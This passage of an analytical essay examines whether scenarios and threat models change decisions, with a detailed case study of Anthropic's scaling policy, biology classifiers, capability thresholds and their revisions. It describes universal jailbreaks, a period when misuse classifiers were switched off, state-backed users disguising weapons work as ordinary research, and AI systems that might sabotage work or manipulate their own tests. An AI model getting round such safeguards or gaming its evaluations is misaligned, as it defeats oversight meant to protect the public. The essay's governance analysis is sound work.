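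The best direct evidence that scenarios change judgements comes from American transport planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three day-long workshops that the researchers ran for public agencies choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants were company executives, government planners and other experts. In the first two workshops, they said whether the agency should make each investment, such as a railway line or a port, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, which the experts read about and discussed in groups. The experts answered the same questions again after seeing their assigned scenario, and once more after hearing about the others.

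Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55 per cent of the judgements changed at the first workshop and 69 per cent at the second. Confidence did not rise or fall overall, and at the second workshop it averaged 81 per cent both before and after. In earlier experiments, scenarios had made MBA students less sure of their forecasts and psychology students more sure. In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) therefore warn executives not to treat scenarios as a cure for overconfidence.

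When experts at the second workshop changed their minds about an investment, they tended to move in the direction their assigned scenario favoured. If the investment was useful in that scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. If it was wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for all changed judgements. At the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency considered how to invest rather than whether to. After they had seen several scenarios, support for the least flexible approach, committing to specific projects at once, fell from 65 to 50 per cent of recommendations, while support for one of the more flexible approaches rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

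These experiments are better than most of the existing evidence, but they have weaknesses. They had no control group because the agencies were using the results for real planning, and some experts would probably have changed their answers just from filling in the questionnaire twice. The result about direction is also partly circular. The researchers counted an investment as useful in a scenario if the group assigned to that scenario voted that it was, and an expert who had come to favour a railway line would both vote for it and recommend it. The shift towards flexible plans is harder to attribute to chance, but a day's discussion with colleagues might have produced it without any scenarios.

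Even if the effect is real, it does not show that scenarios change later choices. The experts gave advice for which nobody would hold them accountable, and the researchers questioned them within about a week. Phadnis and colleagues say they do not know how long the effect lasts.

In a newer experiment that comes closer to actual choices, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a multi-round business strategy game in a laboratory. Players had to change their strategy to succeed, and working through multiple scenarios made them less prone to the harm of sticking with a strategy because it had worked before. But a reader of an AI scenario may lack the players' clear aim and power to change course.

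There are also stories of scenarios that worked. In one, a credit union (a small savings and loan cooperative) had Enron as its only corporate sponsor. Its managers considered scenarios in which they could not depend on Enron for growth, and took steps to reduce their dependence. When Enron collapsed in 2001, the credit union survived. Unlike most readers of AI scenarios, these managers had a specific weakness they could fix themselves. Phadnis and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their workshops, and caution that scenarios may not suit a decision they were not designed for.

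Such stories do not show how often scenarios fail to make a difference, but people in the field think it happens a lot. Phadnis (2025) writes in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that many organisations never fully use what they learn from scenarios in their strategic decisions. The European Environment Agency's review found little compelling evidence for the large claims people often make for scenarios. It found only one study that measured company performance. That study linked the use of scenarios with higher profits in two British industries, but successful firms may simply have more time and money for planning.

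Governments face further obstacles, including departments that work separately and the lack of a single client for a scenario. Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who oversaw the review for the agency, concluded in a separate 2009 article that governments used scenarios mainly for indirect support, such as framing an issue or getting it onto the agenda, and less for designing or choosing policies. This indirect use matches what Weiss called enlightenment, and its effects are just as uncertain.

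So the argument also assumes that some of the people whose understanding changes will later face a relevant choice and be able to act. The value of conceptual use therefore depends on uncertain future decisions. Suppose 10,000 people read a threat model, one in 100 of them later faces a relevant choice, and one in ten of those chooses differently because of it. The threat model has then changed ten decisions. If only one in 1,000 of those facing a choice chooses differently, it has probably changed none. Nobody has good estimates of these fractions for AI, and some of the changed decisions could be worse.

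People who claim that a scenario will shape thinking usually don't specify a reader, a choice or a date, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Epstein holds that a scientific claim must at least specify an observation that would count against it. A researcher could make the claim about scenarios testable by asking 200 officials to list their options for dealing with some AI danger, giving a randomly chosen half of them a threat model, and asking everyone again a year later. If the two groups listed the same options and made the same choices, the threat model had no detectable effect on what officials considered or chose. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that researchers should also look at the reasons people give, because these can change when the choice does not.

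### How vivid detail misleads

The transport experts moved towards whatever suited the scenario they received. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so receiving one was no evidence that it was more likely than another. Psychologists have known since the 1970s and 1980s that a detailed story can have this kind of effect.

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people at a forecasting conference for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the same suspension plus an invasion. Yet the second group's estimates were on average about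 three times as high. This is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story more believable.

Kahneman and Tversky also described a "simulation heuristic", a habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. But when Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students in 1985 to imagine catching a disease, those whose disease had vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A reader of AI scenarios might therefore overrate a dramatic attack and underrate a slow loss of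 control over institutions, because the attack is easier to imagine.

Splitting a danger into several stories can further inflate estimates of its probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described asking experts to think through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. They found so many of the scenarios plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 per cent. The most open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible. They were good at imagining how things might turn out differently, and they gave each new possibility some probability without lowering the others.

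This could change a real decision. Suppose the managers in the earlier example had put the chance that their model was dangerous at 5 per cent, well below the 12.5 per cent at which safeguards became worthwhile. A consultant then describes eight ways it could be dangerous, and the managers give each a 2 per cent chance. If the eight do not overlap, the total is 16 per cent, and the managers should now add the safeguards, even though they have learned nothing about their own model.

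But 5 per cent may have been too low, because people also underrate possibilities that nobody has mentioned. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they left out about half of the causes, people assigned far too little probability to "all other problems", and even experienced mechanics failed to notice how much was missing. A list of eight dangers can correct this underestimate or cause an overestimate, and the managers cannot tell which from the total alone. They could at least write down an estimate before the consultant arrives and put the same effort into imagining how the model might prove harmless. If the probabilities they give the two sets of stories add up to more than 100 per cent, some of them must be too high.

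Convergence Analysis suggests using scenarios to help researchers find the right questions to forecast. Scenarios are a good way to bring up possibilities that people have missed, and forecasters can then estimate the probabilities separately.

### Warnings that suit the people who give them

People with something to gain can also use vivid scenarios to persuade others. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell's scenarios were meant to convince Western governments, the public and the company's own managers that oil multinationals had a lasting role. Its planners presented early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Wack also mentions these presentations, describing them as informal advice.

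In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have gone further than the tobacco industry, which met evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. AI executives, he says, drew attention to the possibility that their products might one day end civilisation, which made current harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic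 had signed, and then praised the industry's voluntary rules.

If he is right, this is symbolic use on a large scale. But his evidence about motive is thin, and he hedges his claims about it. He writes that the moratorium was "perhaps" meant for something else, and that executives "more likely" noticed the power of the story than agreed on it in secret. The order of events fits his account, but it would also fit if politicians became worried because AI systems had suddenly improved.

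The failure to stop work also has an innocent explanation. The letter called for all laboratories to pause together, and an executive can sincerely want that while believing that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a rival. This explanation is less convincing for Musk, who announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Many of the people giving warnings also had no company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has argued for binding regulation. A warning may benefit a company and still be true, and checking it means examining the threat model rather than the people quoting it.

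The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. That counts against the strongest version of Kayser-Bril's argument. However, exposure to a few headlines is much weaker than years of lobbying, and legislators have less time to divide between problems than survey participants do.

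The AI Act fits the theory poorly. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept rules against discrimination and other present harms, and it also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that had hoped to avoid regulation by talking about catastrophe became subject to both sets of rules.

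## Capability thresholds: how AI companies tie threat models to safeguards

Even a convincing warning about AI and biological weapons leaves open which company should do what, and when. AI companies write frontier safety frameworks partly to settle this in advance. These frameworks are built on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified action if a specified condition is met. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, matched each with safeguards, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level.

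A company that makes such a promise has to say what it would do in response to each possible result, as the managers in the earlier example should have done before paying for a study. The promise also makes it harder to interpret an awkward test result generously, because the company has already told the public what the result would mean. Managers have strong reasons to be generous when the launch date is close and a rival has just released something better.

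### Six steps from a danger to a release

Companies move from a danger to a release decision in six steps. They describe a threat model, identify the capability it depends on, test for that capability, set a threshold, choose a matching safeguard, and decide whether to release. A mistake at any step can undermine the rest. If each step independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, all six would be right only 53 per cent of the time.

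Anthropic's main threat model for biology concerns people with a basic technical education who want to make a known weapon. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic assumes that the work would take these people months and require dozens of answers from the model over weeks or longer. The company admits that somebody might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, in which case safeguards designed against prolonged help would protect less than Anthropic expects.

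The relevant capability under this threat model is the ability to give such people significant help. Experts disagree about how much of the help they need is information. Some laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing the job. If novices fail mainly because they lack this skill, a chatbot may not help them much, even if it can supply everything in the textbooks.

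Testing is harder still, because no company can ask volunteers to make a weapon. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether a novice could turn those answers into laboratory work, METR adds. Anthropic tried to test the threat more directly by giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic argues that this comparison matters because a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what the attacker could easily get elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies that July and listed only Anthropic as having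 run a trial of this kind. The groups in that trial had just eight to ten people each.

Testers can also underrate a model by failing to draw out its full abilities. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page the lapses it found in 2024, including tests that left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Tests that rely on human judges may also have very few of them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a 2026 decision about novel weapons, estimates that the evidence may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

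A threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no answer. In Anthropic's planning trial, the threshold was 2.8 times the internet group's score, but nobody has shown that danger begins at 2.8 rather than at 2 or 4. How a company treats a doubtful result therefore matters at least as much as where it sets the threshold. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a positive case that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under that rule, a doubtful result counts in favour of stronger safeguards.

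Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's main defence against biological misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on the company's August Risk Report, reported that for eleven months these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the company had no routine way of finding out. A Claude model that Anthropic later used to search the conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The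 threat model was also incomplete. Anthropic had published a report in February listing ways around its safeguards, and it now concedes that it did not consider the contractors' platforms as a risk in that report.

Executives make the final decision. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough and what follows for deployment. They can accept a weak assessment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February argument that the risk from models automating research was very low.

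### How a danger earns a threshold

Companies can list only so many dangers, and the three best-known frameworks choose them differently.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The other two concern AI that could sabotage important work and AI that could automate research. The policy sets no fixed test for which threat models to include, but it requires the company's Risk Reports to explain how it chose them. In the February report, Anthropic weighed how bad each harm could be, how likely it was, what AI would add, and whether anyone could defend against it or see it coming. Biological attacks qualified even though past ones had been rare and had killed few people, because a pandemic can kill millions and an attack might come without warning. Chemical weapons ranked lower because an attacker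 would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities a chance to step in.

OpenAI uses a checklist. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it tracks a risk, meaning that it sets thresholds and tests new models against them, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
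- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right afterwards.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself met OpenAI's criteria for tracking. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023.

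In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. Those capabilities become its "critical capability levels".

DeepMind's method ties the threshold to the threat model most directly, at least as written. OpenAI's is the easiest for outsiders to argue with, because they can say which criterion a risk meets or fails. But because OpenAI requires that testers can measure the capability, a severe and plausible danger could get further research but no threshold if nobody had invented a test for it. Anthropic keeps a threshold for sabotage by AI systems even though it warns that such systems may learn to detect and manipulate the tests.

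Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. If companies instead compared each new model with what their rivals already sold, each could truthfully find that its own model added very little danger, even as the danger from all of them together kept growing.

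Companies can also change a threshold after setting it. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" a capable team to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, saying that this better matched the threat model. In August, as The Next Web noted, it reported that its models may give such teams significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The blogger Zvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording ignores every other way a model could contribute. Anthropic may be right about what stops weapons programmes, but the change seems to have affected whether its models met the threshold. Readers would therefore want to see the evidence behind it, which is the part of a weapons threat model that a company is least willing to publish.

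*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk identification, which includes risk modelling, was 16 per cent. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent in that category and 54 per cent overall.

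Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero for committing to look for dangers not already on their lists. The managers in the earlier example could work out when safeguards were worth having because they had put figures on the losses. A company that has written only that it will keep risk "acceptable" can't make that calculation, and outsiders can't check whether its threshold is in the right place.

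The scores need careful reading. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, where most of the team behind Touzet's paper on risk modelling also work. They took their ideal from an earlier framework that adapts risk management from other industries. They scored what companies had written down, which may not match what companies do. A company's framework can also score badly and still change a decision, as Anthropic's seems to have done in May 2025.

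### Why Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 the company had released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 is meant to withstand determined attempts at misuse and to keep most thieves from getting the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. A model required ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

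That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that it had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers had found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the stronger protections were necessary.

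The planning trial shows what "could not rule out" meant in practice. These are the figures that Anthropic later gave:

| Participants' tools | Average score | Range given | Multiple of internet score | Protections at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | not given | 1 | none needed |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 31–53% | 1.70 | ASL-2 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 50–76% | 2.53 | ASL-3 |
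| Threshold | 70% | | 2.8 | |

Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But the top of its range was 76 per cent, and a score of 70 per cent would have reached the threshold. Sonnet 4, a cheaper model that came out at the same time, was well below 70 per cent even at the top of its range, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. The company also had other evidence, but on this trial its rule worked as intended and separated two models that were both below the threshold.

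When the possible harm is a catastrophe and the safeguards are cheap, a company can sensibly add them without believing that its model is dangerous, as long as it can't show that the probability is close to zero. In the managers' example, safeguards were worth adding above a 12.5 per cent chance of danger. Suppose the losses from a dangerous model are a hundred times larger, 10,000 without safeguards and 2,000 with them, and the safeguards still cost 10. They are then worth adding above a 0.125 per cent chance (10 ÷ 8,000). ASL-3 seems to have been fairly cheap. Anthropic expected only a moderate increase in computing costs, and in 2026 it described the cost to its operations as reasonable.

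Anthropic says it decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice. So the tests on Opus 4 may have confirmed a decision the company had already made because of Sonnet 3.7's results and the general pace of progress. The tests could still have mattered later, because Anthropic said it might return to ASL-2 if they showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Sonnet 4 is a better example of a test determining the safeguards, because Anthropic's own rule would have required it to give Sonnet 4 the stronger protections too if that model had scored like Opus 4.

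### What the weapons threat model covered

Anthropic's biosecurity advisers had told the company that making a weapon is slow, skilled work that often fails, and that AI would help most through repeated exchanges over a long period. Its engineers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks rather than simply making Claude refuse more. These jailbreaks are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. The engineers trained classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

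Anthropic used the same reasoning to decide what it could leave alone. It did not aim to stop people from getting single, widely available facts, and gave the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, as an example. It also did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

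To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a second person's approval. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, which are so large that stealing them would then take a long time. The controls were meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, activists and corporate spies. The standard did not cover governments that specifically targeted Anthropic, or what the company calls sophisticated insiders, who are employees who have access to the weights or can ask for it.

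Anthropic had widened that last exclusion on 14 May, days before the launch. Until then the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the changelog, Anthropic argues from the threat model that the danger comes from many people using an unguarded Claude, that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affect the risk. The argument is coherent, but the change also lowered a standard that the company was about to have to meet. Readers can't tell from the published reasoning whether the threat model led Anthropic to the narrower standard, which would be instrumental use, or whether the company needed a narrower standard and found support for it in the threat model, which would be symbolic use.

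Later events suggest that the 2025 threat model, which focused on novices, left out state-sponsored weapons developers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities that the company had disrupted since the previous December. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read the report before publication, said it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about a later model, warns that such users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier that looks for a novice's questions could easily miss these users.

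### An insider's account

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy and led its rewrite in 2026. When the new version came out that February, he gave a personal account of what the old one had achieved.

He credits the policy with one clear success. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, on the topics the classifiers cover, without something very like it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Other people had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, decide on exemptions, and get the cloud companies that also sell Claude to run the same system. Those people had different managers and other priorities,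 and some had their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

Writing down the case for the safeguards also made people reluctant to weaken them, though it didn't forbid them to. Karnofsky describes many later discussions about relaxing or changing a classifier in which somebody pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next published update.

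He is much less sure about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, which he thinks was good. But it also directed attention to weight theft and limits on outgoing data, and he worries that dull general improvements got less attention. Employees disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant defending against skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company could probably have met without the data limits.

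The threat model helps to explain the difference. It gave the classifier teams a fairly definite target, which was to stop a novice who needs months of help. For security, it implied that theft was the less likely route to disaster, yet the policy required a large effort to prevent theft. Karnofsky's own explanation is that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that only the jailbreak goal was both.

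### The trial with novices

Nine months after the launch of Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial whose results were forthcoming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) probably describes that trial, although it was published six days before Karnofsky called the results forthcoming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, was among the study's funders, and Anthropic (2026) mentions having supported an extensive laboratory trial.

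The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in the Boston area. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without the classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

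Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 per cent to 55), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further through the tasks on almost every step the researchers tracked. Combining all the results after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

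The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the trial's core tasks, but only nine people did. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect on novices using mid-2025 models, but poor evidence against a moderate one. It also left out steps that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

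Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast fits the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, and suggests that a company testing only written answers will overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

The trial could have changed what Anthropic did. The company had said it might lift the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, one of the models that participants could use, if the model turned out to be below the threshold. A large, precise study that found no benefit would have been a reason to lift them, while a study that found a large benefit would have given Anthropic evidence to show governments. The result was too imprecise for either purpose. Anthropic called the evidence ambiguous, added that more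 powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, and kept the protections. A bigger trial would have had a better chance of changing the decision about Opus 4, but by early 2026 Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4.6.

### What would Anthropic have done without the threat model?

Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway, so what the policy changed, if anything, was the conditions of release.

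The evidence that a threat model changed decisions is strongest for the design of the safeguards. Anthropic's engineers defended against universal jailbreaks and let single facts through because they believed that an attacker would need months of help. If they had believed that one good answer was enough, these choices would have made no sense. The company wrote down this reasoning at the time, and it leads to particular engineering decisions, so readers can follow it without relying on anyone's claims about motives.

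It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have built strong classifiers at all without its policy. Karnofsky's account has some support, because Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, seven months before the launch, already included classifiers that would check questions and answers in real time. So the company did not invent the link between the policy and the classifiers afterwards. But OpenAI also acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025. OpenAI had its own framework, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effect of having a policy from the effect of a concern shared across the industry at the time.

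Karnofsky had good access, and some of what he reports is unflattering to his own side. He takes responsibility for having overemphasised the security of weights, and he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got. But he also helped to invent these policies and was defending a new version with looser commitments, so he had reasons to find that the policies had worked but that their strict parts had not. He could see colleagues citing the policy in meetings, but neither he nor a disinterested observer could see what they would have done without it.

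Karnofsky's evidence is also mostly about the policy, and less about the threat model behind it. Teams might have coordinated just as well around a public promise to resist jailbreaks on some other subject. Biological weapons were the subject because of the threat model, and Karnofsky does not consider novices with such weapons the worst danger from AI. Anthropic could settle some of this by publishing its internal plans from 2023 and 2024, which would show whether its researchers meant to build classifiers before the policy gave them a reason to, and for what purpose.

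## When the written rule and the company's decision come apart

Karnofsky wrote his account to explain version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The central promise of earlier versions, according to GovAI, was to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic was not willing to do that, and the new version withdrew the promise. Six weeks later the company held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, although the policy has no threshold for that danger and no rule required the company to act.

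### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the dangers in a table. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what it thinks every leading developer should do. The columns differ most where safeguards are expensive. If a model could help expert teams make novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4. Its recommendation for the industry would probably mean Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop even governments from stealing a model. GovAI notes that Anthropic had committed to providing that kind of security itself under the old policy.

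Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. The public faces the combined risk from every company's models. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

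The managers' example shows how much rivals can matter. In its catastrophic version, cheap safeguards cut the loss from a dangerous model by 8,000. Suppose instead that only a long pause, costing 1,000, would achieve that reduction. Pausing is then the better choice if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 12.5 per cent (1,000 ÷ 8,000). If rivals' models would cause three quarters of that loss anyway, the pause saves only 2,000, and the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. If the pause lets a reckless developer take the lead, it may save nothing, and then even a very alarming threat model wouldn't justify it.

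That reasoning is sound within limits, but every company in the race can use it, and each one that does gives the others another reason to do the same. Version 3.0 tries to address this with two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, and it will wait until it can do the same. Anthropic will seldom be able to confirm either condition. Karnofsky himself expects these promises to do little good or harm, because it is very hard for a company to know how well its rivals protect their models.

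### A threshold that a company would rather not announce

Anthropic's other argument concerned honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have obliged the company to protect it against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross one within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time except by stopping AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much. A declaration would therefore have badly damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt strong pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed a threshold, although he does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

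This pressure can affect a company's decision even if nobody lies. Suppose honest estimates of how much AI has sped up the company's research range from 1.7 to 2.3 times, and the threshold is 2. The company could defend an estimate on either side of the threshold, but if reaching it means stopping work, the company will tend to settle on an estimate below it.

Anthropic's old policy had a lower threshold for automated research, set at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy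 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

A generous reading is that the lower level no longer made much difference, because Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached that level. Still, a company that removes a level after finding it can barely deny having reached it should not expect outsiders to take the generous reading on trust.

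Anthropic has since redefined the remaining threshold twice. In April it specified that the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity does not count. The July version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain, which twice as much research effort would not necessarily produce.

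The July revision also excludes a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays flat because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because its threat model concerns AI improving AI at an ever faster rate, and a flat trend is poor evidence of that. The reasoning is good, but both changes also ruled out readings of the old wording under which Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

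### The grey zone

Karnofsky thinks the old policy rested on a mistaken picture. In 2023 he imagined something like a single risk threshold, which a company would reach before its models did serious harm but late enough to have evidence to persuade governments to act. He now describes a "grey zone" that begins when a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low and ends when it can convince others that the risk is high, which may be years later. Anthropic entered this zone with Opus 4 in May 2025 and was still in it after the large randomised trial with novices.

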